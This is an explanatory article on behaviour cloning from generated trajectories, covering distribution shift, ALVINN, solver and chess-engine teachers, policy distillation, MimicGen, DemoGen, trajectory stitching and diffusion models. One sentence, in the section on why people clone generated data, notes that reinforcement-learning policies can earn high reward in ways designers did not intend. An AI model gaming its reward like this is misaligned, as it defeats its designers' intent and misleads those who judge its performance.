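# Behaviour cloning on generated trajectories: how distribution shift and data quality limit the cloned policy

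## What behaviour cloning is and why its data are often generated

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act from examples. A computer records a task as a list of situations, each with the action that followed. Supervised learning, which fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then turns the list into a rule that gives similar actions in similar situations. Behaviour cloning is the most basic form of imitation learning, the family of methods that derive behaviour from demonstrations. Engineers have used it to steer vehicles since around 1990, and they now apply it to robot arms and to language models that operate software. A person sometimes supplies the demonstrations, but very often they come from a program, such as a planner, a simulator or another trained model.

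For a car that has to keep its lane, the *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next: the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. A real car usually has a camera image instead of these numbers, and such partial information is called an *observation*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the same algorithms run on observations, though performance may drop when the image leaves out something important. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action; π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If the car decides ten times a second and drives for a minute, the episode has a *horizon* H of 600 decisions, and the full record of its states and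 actions is a *trajectory*.

Two scores describe how the drive went. If the car earns a reward for every metre of progress, its *return* is the total reward over the episode. The *cost* is a separate total, which here goes up by one at each step in which a wheel is over the line, and a designer will usually set a limit on it. The two scores must be separate because a car that cuts every bend can have both a high return and a high cost. Whatever produced the recorded actions is the *teacher*, and the policy that copies them is the *student*.

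### The objective

Cloning begins by cutting the trajectories into single pairs of state and action and pooling the pairs in a dataset D. A hundred one-minute drives yield 60,000 pairs. Training then adjusts the student's parameters θ, the numbers inside a neural network, so as to make the teacher's actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

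The logarithm is used for convenience because, if the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of 60,000 factors, and taking logs turns that product into a sum. Suppose the car can only go left, straight or right, and the teacher went left. A student that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 scores −0.36 on that pair, and one that gives it 0.1 scores −2.30. As Santana points out, independence is a simplification, since consecutive actions in one drive depend on each other.

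Steering angles are continuous, and for them the usual practice is to have the network output one number, μ(s), and to minimise its squared distance from the teacher's action:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in \mathcal{D}} \lVert a - \mu_\theta(s) \rVert^2$$

This is equivalent to the first formula if the policy is a bell curve centred on μ(s) with a fixed width σ. The log-probability of action a is then −(a − μ(s))²/2σ² plus a constant, so the same parameters solve both problems. The squared form has its own weakness, because it averages the different actions a teacher takes in the same situation. If the teacher passes a parked van sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the least-squares answer is to steer between the two, into the van. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the milder example of a cup that people hold either by the handle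 or by the rim.

Neither formula contains the return or the cost. The aims of the task enter only implicitly, through the teacher's actions, as *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, notes in passing. If the teacher clips the kerb on right-hand bends, a student that clips it too is scored as correct. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has the policy try out actions and adjusts it to raise the return. Offline reinforcement learning also tries to raise the return, but it uses a fixed log of actions and rewards instead of new trials.

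### Two averages over different states

Every term in the cloning sum is for a state that the teacher reached. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) states that maximising the log-probability is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between teacher and student, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. States that never occur in the demonstrations have no weight in this average, so the student's behaviour in them depends on how the network extrapolates.

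Once the student drives, its own actions determine which states come next. Write d with a subscript for the distribution of states over an episode when a given policy is acting, and ℓ(s, π) for the student's disagreement with the teacher in state s. In essentially this notation, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the difference between what cloning minimises and what one would want it to minimise:

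$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{teacher}}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]}_{\text{training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]}_{\text{deployment}}$$

The loss in the brackets is the same, and only the states differ. *Distribution shift* is this difference between the states in the training data and the states the student meets in its own rollouts, which are episodes where the student's actions affect the states that follow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), uses the statistical term "covariate shift". An image classifier's errors do not cause such a shift, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

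A small heading error can take the student outside the teacher's data within seconds. Suppose the teacher stays within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre, and the student drives at 20 metres per second with a heading that is off by half a degree. The car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second, so it leaves the band that the recordings cover after little more than a second. Without a correction, a car of ordinary width in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the line after about five seconds. To stay in the lane, the student has to make a correction for which it has no example. Ross and colleagues cite a proof that in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

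The right-hand average is hard to minimise directly because its states are available only by running the student, and they change whenever training changes the student. Ross and colleagues note that this makes the optimisation problem non-convex (it can have many separate low points) even when the loss is convex. A fixed recording also lacks the teacher's answers for those states. So engineers minimise the left-hand average and hope that this also lowers the right-hand one, which it may not. Gao and colleagues report that in robomimic, a comparison of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, a low loss on held-out data did not guarantee success at the task. Held-out pairs also come from the teacher's trajectories, so they too leave out states that only the student reaches.

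### ALVINN

The problem is nearly as old as the method. Dean Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network's main input was a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, and its output was a choice among 45 curvatures, from sharp left to sharp right.

Pomerleau trained this first version on computer-generated road scenes rather than data from a human driver. Photographs of real roads in enough different conditions were hard to collect, and changing the camera's angle would have meant collecting them all again. He wrote a program that drew 1,200 scenes with varied lighting and road positions and orientations. The target for each scene was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through these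 scenes, the network came within two units of the right curvature on about 90% of new simulated scenes. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

The drawn roads appeared from many positions, so the data included plenty of off-centre views. However, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that drawing the scenes took about six hours of computer time and that roads with several lanes would have needed a far more complicated generator. The drawings also differed from real roads in ways that affected driving. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that was trained on synthetic roads with gentler curves than the test road and failed to cope with a sharp bend.

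Pomerleau therefore had a person drive the van while the network trained on the live camera image, with the driver's current steering direction as the target. This removed the mismatch in appearance, but a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the data contained almost no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau had already warned of this problem in the 1988 paper. Long straight stretches were also a problem, because a run of near-identical images could erase what the network had learned about curves.

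Pomerleau generated the missing situations in software, because asking the driver to swerve would have put the swerves into the data along with the recoveries, and the network would have copied both. For each camera image, the program computed 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to six degrees off course. Because the camera's position relative to the ground was known, the program could calculate the change in perspective geometrically. To correct the steering target, a simple model took the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the direction that would bring the displaced van to that same point. The program therefore computed both the images and the steering targets for positions in which nobody had driven.

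The 15 images then replaced 15 older ones in a working set of 200, the network trained once on the whole set, and the cycle repeated. About 50 cycles, or about five minutes of driving at four miles per hour, were enough. The network could then follow the training road, and stretches it had not trained on, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

ALVINN's training data included generated images to deal with distribution shift, but these covered only the problems its designer had anticipated. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side, the network drove well in one direction but veered from side to side in the other. Inspection of its internal units showed that it relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting the training images sideways had added positions across the road, but the ditch stayed on the right in every image. Mirroring the images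 might have helped. *Ratatouille* mirrors its data by flipping each recorded scene, people and path together, about the robot's forward axis.

### Why people clone generated data

The most obvious reason to generate data is that attempts with a real robot take time and energy, wear out equipment, and often need a person to supervise and reset the scene. Gao and colleagues describe MimicGen, a system that produced more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks by adapting roughly 200 human ones to new object positions in simulation.

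Some data are also too dangerous to collect. A lane-keeping student most needs to see states in which a wheel is near the line and the car is pointing the wrong way, but no one should have to create these at speed on a public road. A simulator can start an episode in such a state. Gammelli and colleagues make a related point in favour of imitation in general, that letting a robot explore by trial and error can be costly or unsafe, especially when it works close to people.

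Another reason to generate data is that an excellent teacher may be unfit to run in the car. A planner that searches through many possible futures before each decision might need several seconds, but the car has only a tenth of a second. With cloning, the planner can run offline for as long as it needs, and the student makes each decision with one pass through a network. ALVINN's computers could already process 25 images a second this way in 1990. The teacher may also depend on information the student lacks. In a simulator, it can use exact positions and friction, while the student learns to reach similar decisions from sensor readings. Gao and colleagues trace this approach to work on four-legged walking robots. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner to teach a policy to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from features of the screen image. Cloning also applies to language models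 if the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text or the next command to a tool. A large model's transcripts can then train a smaller one that takes less compute to run.

With a good simulator, a policy can instead be trained by reinforcement learning, which Gammelli and colleagues say may be more effective when trials are easy to run. But reinforcement learning requires a reward function, which is hard to write, and the policy can earn high reward in ways the designer did not intend. It can also fail to find a solution. In the robomimic study, cloning from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. Where a competent teacher already exists, copying it is usually simpler, and the main question is then how well the copy performs.

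### From generator to rollout

Most work of this kind has four stages: generate, filter, clone and roll out. For the car, a planner might generate the data by driving 10,000 simulated minutes from random starting positions. Some of those drives will be poor, because the planner ran out of time or because no good drive was possible from the starting position.

The filter determines which drives the student copies. Gammelli and colleagues describe a simple one that ranks trajectories by return and keeps the top k per cent. For safety, a designer can also discard any drive whose cost exceeds the limit. MimicGen keeps only successful executions. Rewards thus re-enter the method, but only to select examples, and the training objective doesn't change. Gao and colleagues observe that keeping only successes biases a dataset towards what was already easy to do. In the lane example, the drives that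 began with a wheel on the line contain the recoveries but are also the most likely to fail a strict cost test, so a careless filter can recreate the gap that Pomerleau's shifted images had closed.

Cloning then fits the student to the remaining data, using one of the two formulas above. The student's own return and cost can be measured only in the last stage, when it acts alone. The sequence can also run as a loop, as in DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed. DAgger collects the states from the student's rollouts, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken, adds the labelled states to the dataset and trains the student again.

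## Generating trajectories with solvers, simulators and edited demonstrations

A *solver* computes an action from an explicit model of the task, usually by searching through possible futures. It is convenient for generating training data because it can label any state with an action, including states that no good policy would reach. Engineers can choose the states first and then use computing time to label them. Most other generators have to perform the task, so their data contain only the states they pass through.

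### Solvers as teachers

Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best of many possible combinations, as in timetabling or vehicle routing. When decisions come one at a time, solving the whole problem again before each one can take too long. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) studies a simulated clinic with this difficulty. About 100 patients telephone during a booking period, and the policy must assign each one a physician or turn them away before the next call. About a quarter of the callers are urgent, and they tend to ring late. Turning away an urgent patient adds 200 to the penalty, and turning away anyone else adds 50. Assigning a physician other than the preferred one adds 20 for an urgent patient and 5 for anyone else. A good policy therefore keeps some capacity free for people who have not rung yet.

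At each call, the teacher sampled 30 possible continuations of the day and used an integer-programming solver to find the decision with the lowest average penalty across them. Gawas and colleagues trained the student, a network with 64 hidden units, on about 400,000 labelled states from 4,000 simulated sessions. On 1,000 new sessions, the average penalty was 1,647 for the teacher, 1,679 for the student and 3,380 for a greedy rule that gives patients their preferred physician whenever possible. The teacher took about 31 hours to run the test sessions, ten at a time, while the student makes each decision in milliseconds. Training, including the labelling, took nearly 24 hours.

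Labels that took less computation were often good enough. With five sampled futures instead of 30, the student's penalty rose only to 1,758 and training took under four hours. The solver can also stop early, once its answer is provably within a set percentage of the optimum. Tightening that limit from 2% to 1% roughly doubled the training time and made almost no difference to the student, but a limit of 10% made the student clearly worse.

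A network that outputs a whole schedule directly may produce an infeasible one, even though every schedule in its training data was valid, because nothing in the network enforces the constraints. Engineers then have to repair the schedule, which can make it somewhat worse.

### What to copy from a chess engine

Chess allows a much larger experiment. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning for 15.3 billion moves and identified a best move for about 530 million positions. Without parallel computing, this would have taken about 24 years.

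They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on different parts of these labels. The clone learned to predict the engine's best move. A second network learned to predict the chance of winning from each position, and played the move that left its opponent with the lowest chance of winning. A third, trained on move values, learned to predict the chance of winning after each possible move, and played the move with the highest chance. The networks compared here each had 9 million parameters. Elo is the chess rating scale.

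| Training target | Puzzles solved | Elo lead over the clone, same games | Elo lead over the clone, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 65.7% | – | – |
| Position values | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Move values | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the same games yield about 30 times as many move values as best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues trained every network on 40 million examples, the two value networks became about equally strong. Both still led the clone by about 250 points, an expected score of about 81%. If anything, this comparison favoured the clone, because finding one best move took an engine call for every legal move, while a value took only one call. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the clone did worse largely because it was trained only on the best actions. A best-move label is the same whether the second-best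 move was nearly as good or would have lost the queen. However, the clone needs only one pass through the network per turn, while the value networks must evaluate every legal move.

The strongest network had 270 million parameters and learned move values from all 10 million games. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. In a tournament between programs, it scored 2,299, well below its teacher's 2,711. It took 57 milliseconds per position on average, compared with the teacher's 1.5 seconds.

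Giving the engine ten times as long to analyse positions did not improve the student, but the choice of training positions had a large effect. Ruoss and colleagues had removed repeated positions, so a common opening counted no more than a rare middlegame. When they sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. This probably exaggerates the effect, because puzzles are unusual positions.

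The labels also gave every forced win that Stockfish found the same value, 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or ten. This flaw appeared only in play, where the student could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and it sometimes drew or even lost from a won position. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### Copying policies trained by reinforcement learning

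For many tasks, no available solver is fast enough, but reinforcement learning in a simulator can produce a capable policy. Engineers can then run that policy, record its rollouts and train a second network on them, which is called *policy distillation*. This is useful if the second network can be smaller than the original, or if one network can replace several.

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) did this for Atari video games. The teachers were deep Q-networks, which use the screen image to estimate Q, the total future reward for each joystick action, with later rewards counting for less. The teacher takes the action with the highest Q. Unlike in DAgger, only the teachers played during data collection.

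Rusu and colleagues compared three losses. One was ordinary cloning of the teacher's best action. Another fitted the student's outputs to the teacher's Q-values by squared error. The last one turned the Q-values into probabilities p and minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and the student's policy:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}, \qquad \min_\theta \sum_{s\in\mathcal D}\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

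The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10.00, 9.98 and 9.50. With τ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23, which hardly distinguishes the actions. With τ = 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues used, they are about 0.88, 0.12 and practically zero. The student then learns that the first action is best, the second is close and the third is bad. Ordinary cloning would hide the near-tie, and squared error would barely penalise a student that swapped the first two.

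On the game Breakout, the student reached 34% of its teacher's score with squared error, 78% with ordinary cloning and 95% with the KL loss. The KL loss also did best in the other three games tested, and on Q*bert its student reached 155% of the teacher's score. In chess, learning values worked better than cloning. The chess values were chances of winning on a fixed scale from 0 to 100%, which the networks learned as categories. Atari Q-values have no fixed scale, and the differences that decide an action can be tiny. Richer labels seem to help only if the loss gives weight to these small differences.

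Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters outperformed it on average over ten games, and students 15 times smaller roughly matched it. Rusu and colleagues suspect that a deep Q-network needs its size to learn, but that the finished policy is simpler. They also trained one network to play all ten games. It averaged 89% of the separate teachers' scores, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest.

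Engineers still use the method. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), for example, applies the same loss to shrink a controller for mobile networks. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the data usually come from the trained teacher's rollouts. These data are easy to collect but contain few recoveries from mistakes.

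### MimicGen

*MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that adapts a few human demonstrations of a robot-arm task. The system first cuts each demonstration into segments that each concern one object. In one task, Square, the robot picks up a square nut and fits it over a peg. The first segment ends when the robot's fingers touch the nut, and the second ends when the nut is on the peg. A person has to specify the order of objects in advance, and during generation the system needs each object's pose (position and orientation) at the start of its segment.

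The simulator then puts the objects in new places, and MimicGen picks a demonstration to adapt. It keeps the gripper's motion the same relative to the object. Let O be the object's pose in the human demonstration, O′ its pose in the new scene, and C with subscript t the pose that the gripper was aiming for at step t, all written as 4 × 4 matrices relative to the room. The new target is

$$C'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,C_t$$

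Here O⁻¹ converts the old target into a pose relative to the old object, and O′ converts that into a pose in the new scene. Suppose the nut lay unrotated at (50, 20) on the table, in centimetres, and the gripper aimed for (50, 30). The target's offset from the nut was (0, 10). If the nut now lies at (80, 40) and has turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the turn rotates the offset to (−10, 0), and the gripper aims for (70, 40).

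The gripper may be away from the start of the new segment, so MimicGen inserts a straight-line movement, usually of five steps. The robot then carries out the motion with a little random noise, opening and closing the gripper as the person did. The process repeats for each segment. MimicGen saves the states and actions if the task succeeds and discards the attempt if it fails. The noise makes more attempts fail but improves the students. Without it, their success rate on Square fell from 90.7% to 72.0%. The noise probably helps because it pushes the arm off its path and the next command steers it back, so the data include small recoveries.

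For most tasks one person gave ten demonstrations, and MimicGen generated 1,000 successful ones for each range of starting positions. The students in the table took camera images as input.

| Task | Ten human demonstrations | 1,000 generated, original starts | 1,000 generated, broader starts | 1,000 generated, hardest starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 11.3% | 90.7% | 73.3% | 49.3% |
| Threading | 19.3% | 98.0% | 60.7% | 38.0% |
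| Coffee | 74.0% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Three Piece Assembly | 1.3% | 82.0% | 62.7% | 13.3% |

These numbers are slightly optimistic, because each is the best result from repeated evaluations during training. They fall from left to right because the same 1,000 demonstrations had to cover more arrangements, and failed attempts left gaps in that coverage. Distribution shift alone doesn't explain the fall, since the students in each column trained and tested on the same range of starts.

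Mandlekar and colleagues also compared 200 generated demonstrations, made from ten human ones, with 200 human demonstrations. In most cases, students trained on the two sets performed about equally well. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but increasing it to 5,000 added little.

A student can be much more reliable than the process that generated its data. In a gear-assembly task with a wider range of starting states, only 8.2% of MimicGen's attempts succeeded, but the student succeeded 74.0% of the time. MimicGen follows its planned motion without checking the result, while the student receives a new image at each step. Successful trajectories can still be hard to learn from. On a real robot, 82.3% of attempts to stack blocks succeeded, but the student succeeded only 36% of the time. For safety, the real robot took 50 steps instead of five to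 join segments, and these slow movements had little connection to the camera images. The same change in simulation cut a stacking student's success rate from 99.3% to 68.7%.

### Generating data without running the robot

On real hardware, MimicGen needs the robot to perform every attempt and a person to reset the objects. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimated that one of their datasets would take 84 hours to make this way. Their system, DemoGen, produced it in 22 seconds by computing both the actions and the observations.

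DemoGen starts from one human demonstration. It moves the segments in which the robot handles an object to match the object's new position, as MimicGen does, and plans new movements between them. The observations are point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a depth camera. DemoGen shifts the points that belong to the object and the gripper to where they would be in the new scene. On eight real tasks, average success rose from 11.0% with the original demonstration to 74.6% with the generated data. The generated data had objects at or near the test positions, so the result shows that DemoGen can fill in a known workspace but is weaker evidence about positions outside it.

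The edited observations are imperfect because a single camera sees only one side of an object, and moving the recorded points does not reveal the side that would face the camera in the new position. Xue and colleagues found that success declined as objects moved further from their original positions, and that adding more generated data eventually stopped helping. DemoGen also does not execute the trajectories it generates, so it cannot check whether they succeed. It depends on a controller accurate enough to carry out the computed motions.

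Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) extended MimicGen in *MESA* to generate about 14,000 demonstrations for 127 one-armed and two-armed tasks in a robot benchmark. The original method could produce sweeping motions and make the robot collide with itself when objects moved a long way, so they added a step that optimises the trajectory. They also joined segments from different tasks to make demonstrations of tasks that nobody had performed.

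Even so, generated data of this kind add new arrangements and combinations more easily than new kinds of object. In Wilcox and colleagues' tests, the best model trained on the demonstrations, which had been pretrained on other robot data, succeeded in 68.7% of attempts at familiar two-armed tasks but 18.6% of attempts with new categories of object. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model that controlled the arms through software tools and was not trained on the demonstrations, succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 52.4% with new categories.

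### Success filters favour easy starts

Because MimicGen keeps only successes, its data over-represent the starts from which it succeeds most often. Suppose a nut starts near the robot half the time and far away half the time, and that generation succeeds in 90% of near cases and 10% of far ones. Of every 1,000 saved trajectories, 900 then begin near and 100 far, although the student will meet both equally often. In general, with p(s₀) as the probability of a start and g(s₀) as the generator's success rate from it,

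$$p(s_0 \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p(s_0)\,g(s_0)}{\sum_{s} p(s)\,g(s)}$$

A designer could require 500 successes from each region, but the far region would then need about 5,000 attempts. If the generator never succeeds from some starting point, more attempts won't help. This skew arises before anyone ranks or selects the finished trajectories for quality.

Mandlekar and colleagues looked for bias by dividing the possible starting arrangements into bins and counting how many contained at least one saved trajectory. Coverage was 98.8% for Coffee with broader starts but only 71% for Threading, and they concluded that some datasets were probably quite biased. The Threading figure is weak evidence, because 1,000 trajectories sampled uniformly at random would have filled only about 75% of the 729 bins. Three Piece Assembly, at 43.5%, is stronger evidence, although some of its empty bins may be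 arrangements in which the pieces would overlap.

The filter can also keep more trajectories from some demonstrations than from others. In the gear-assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 saved trajectories came from three of the ten human demonstrations, although MimicGen had tried all ten about equally often. The filter checks only whether the task was completed, so it can keep a trajectory in which the arm hits another object.

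### Teachers that know more than the student

Exact object positions from a simulator often make it easier to build a strong teacher, but a student with only a camera may be unable to copy it.

Suppose a bolt lies behind a box, ten centimetres to the left or right with equal probability. A successful grasp earns 1 point, each movement subtracts 0.1, and the episode ends after one reach. The teacher knows where the bolt is and reaches straight for it, for a return of 0.9. The student's camera image is the same in both cases. A student trained with squared error reaches for the middle and always misses. A student that learns the probability of each reach goes left or right at random and averages 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

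More data from the same teacher would not help, because none of its trajectories shows how to find the bolt. A teacher limited to the camera would lift the camera to look behind the box, then reach for the bolt, earning a return of 0.8. The student can copy both movements and earn the same return, so it does better with this teacher than with the original one, even though this teacher is weaker.

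The clinic experiment shows the same reversal. Gawas and colleagues also tried a teacher that was given every future call. Its average penalty was 1,299, the lowest of all, but its student's was 2,137, compared with 1,679 for the student of the teacher that sampled possible futures. The teacher given future calls could use them to fill the schedule and turned away only 1.2% of urgent patients, while its student had to fill the schedule without them and turned away 15%.

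DAgger only partly solved the problem. It cut the penalty for the all-knowing teacher's student by 8.5%, to 1,957, but improved the other teachers' students by less than 1%. It added examples of how to recover from the student's own decisions, but the labels still depended on future calls that the student could not see.

In MimicGen, exact poses determine the generated motions, but the student may have to infer those poses from images of 84 by 84 pixels. Students given the exact poses did better on some hard variants, such as the hardest version of Threading (60.7% against 38.0%). Students given images did better on Coffee Preparation with its original starts (97.3% against 76.0%). The comparison doesn't show whether information is missing from the images or just hard to extract, and more training data can help only if it is hard to extract.

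## Generating trajectories with learned models

A simulator contains the rules of the task, so its trajectories at least happen inside the simulation. Without a good simulator, engineers can fit models to recorded trajectories and use the models to generate some of the states, actions or rewards. A *forward dynamics model* predicts the next state, and an *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action that led from one state to the next. A trajectory made this way may never have happened and may be impossible.

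### Trajectory stitching

If a log contains one walk that starts well and ends in a fall, and another that starts badly and ends well, cloning copies both. *Trajectory stitching* instead joins the good start to the good end. Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, designed a version that improves the data without changing the cloning algorithm. Every state in the stitched trajectories comes from the log, and the models supply only the actions and rewards at the joins.

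The method goes through each trajectory from its first state. At a state s, whose recorded next state is s′, it searches the rest of the log for a better next state ŝ′. To save computing time, it considers only states close to s′ and states that followed a state close to s. A candidate has to pass two tests:

$$\min_i \hat p_i(\hat s' \mid s) > \max_i \hat p_i(s' \mid s), \qquad V(\hat s') > V(s')$$

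Each p̂_i is a neural network that gives a Gaussian probability density for the next state. Disagreement among the networks is a sign of uncertainty, so the method accepts a new step only if its lowest density estimate exceeds the highest estimate for the step that really happened. If several candidates pass, the method takes the one with the highest V, which estimates the total future reward from a state.

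The first test is needed because distance alone does not reliably show whether one action can take the robot from one state to another. Two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but no single action connects them. The learned densities can also be inaccurate. If the robot always went left or right from s, a single bell curve fitted to the next states peaks straight ahead, so a state there from another trajectory can pass the test.

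An inverse dynamics model, trained on the log, then generates a plausible action for moving from s to ŝ′, and another network predicts the reward for that step. The new path continues from ŝ′ and may include more joins later. It replaces the original trajectory only if its total reward is more than 10% higher, a margin that allows for errors in the predicted rewards. After going through the whole log, the method retrains V on the new dataset and starts again. Hepburn and Montana ran five passes.

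The tests used recorded data from three simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level. Each cell gives the score for plain cloning, then the score for cloning after stitching.

| Source of the recorded data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 55.3 → 64.3 | 42.9 → 43.2 | 75.6 → 78.8 |
| That policy's training history | 29.6 → 50.2 | 38.5 → 39.8 | 34.7 → 61.5 |
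| Mediocre and expert policies | 62.3 → 94.8 | 60.7 → 86.9 | 108.2 → 108.8 |
| Expert policy | 111.0 → 111.8 | 92.9 → 93.2 | 109.0 → 108.9 |

Stitching helped most when the log mixed good and bad behaviour. But on the data that was half mediocre and half expert, keeping only the expert half would have worked at least as well, since plain cloning of expert data scores 111.0, 92.9 and 109.0. The training histories are better evidence for stitching because they have no separate expert half, though the Hopper result on them varied widely between runs.

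### Recorded return and achievable return

Stitched trajectories are never run, so their recorded returns are partly predictions. Suppose a stitched trajectory has a recorded return of 100, but the join works only 60% of the time and the robot gets 20 when the join fails. A policy that copies the trajectory perfectly then has an expected return of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

In general, let Ĵ be the average return recorded in the generated data, and J(π) the average return that a policy π really earns. If π with subscript D is a perfect copy of the actions in the data, the gap between the recorded return and the student's return splits into two parts:

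$$\hat J - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\hat J - J(\pi_D)}_{\text{generation error}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_D) - J(\pi)}_{\text{copying error}}$$

If the student in the example earns 61, the generation error is 32 and the copying error is 7. A larger network or more data from the same generator may reduce the copying error, but not the generation error.

The whole gap has a simple upper bound. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of trajectories, and it runs from 0 to 1. Let P̂ be the distribution of generated trajectories and P with subscript π the distribution of the student's real rollouts. If the recorded rewards are right for the states and actions shown, and every return lies between R_min and R_max, then

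$$\left|\hat J - J(\pi)\right| \le (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, P_\pi)$$

This bound holds because turning one distribution into the other means moving a total probability of TV between trajectories, and each unit moved changes the average return by at most the full range of returns. For the perfect copy in the example, 40% of the probability moves and the range is 80, so the bound is 32, which equals the gap. The bound is usually much looser, because two trajectories that differ by a millimetre count as entirely different. A generator with tiny, harmless errors everywhere can therefore have a TV of 1. If the recorded rewards are also wrong, their average error over an episode must be added to the bound.

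Selecting paths by predicted return makes generation error worse, because it favours paths whose predictions are too high. Suppose a recorded trajectory returned 70, and five candidate replacements would also really return 70. If each prediction is independently 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability, the highest prediction is 80 in 31 cases out of 32. That passes the 10% test, so the new path replaces the recorded one even though its real return is no higher.

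Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, measured how often stitched steps are impossible. For each step, they tried random actions in the simulator and counted a violation if none led close to the intended next state. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, 17.4% of steps were violations when one model planned the states and an inverse dynamics model filled in the actions. If violations were independent, a ten-step join would have none about 15% of the time. The measure may overestimate violations, since random sampling can miss an action that works.

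Their own method had a violation rate of 5.3%. It chooses what to join by estimating how many steps apart two states are, instead of using physical distance. It also generates the actions first, runs them through a learned forward model, and corrects them according to how far the predicted path misses its target. The average score over four tasks was 18.6 with the original data, 22.2 with the inverse-dynamics method and 36.8 with theirs. These students were trained with offline reinforcement learning, so the size of the gain may be different with cloning.

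### Diffusion models of trajectories

Hepburn and Montana's method can only rearrange recorded states. A *diffusion model*, the kind of model behind many image generators, can produce new ones. It treats a stretch of trajectory as an array x₀ with one column per time step. Training adds random noise ε to real examples, at levels k from slight to overwhelming, and teaches a network to predict the noise:

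$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, y, k)\rVert^2$$

The factor ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k rises, and y is a label such as the trajectory's return. To generate a trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. It can also ask for a high return. Training sometimes leaves the label blank (∅), so the network learns to predict the noise with and without it, and generation then exaggerates the difference:

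$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\right]$$

A larger ω pushes the result further towards whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories in the data.

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure to control robots directly. The model generates only states, because motor commands tend to be jerky and hard to model. An inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. The controller is slow because it generates a new plan before every action. Cloning trajectories generated in advance avoids this delay.

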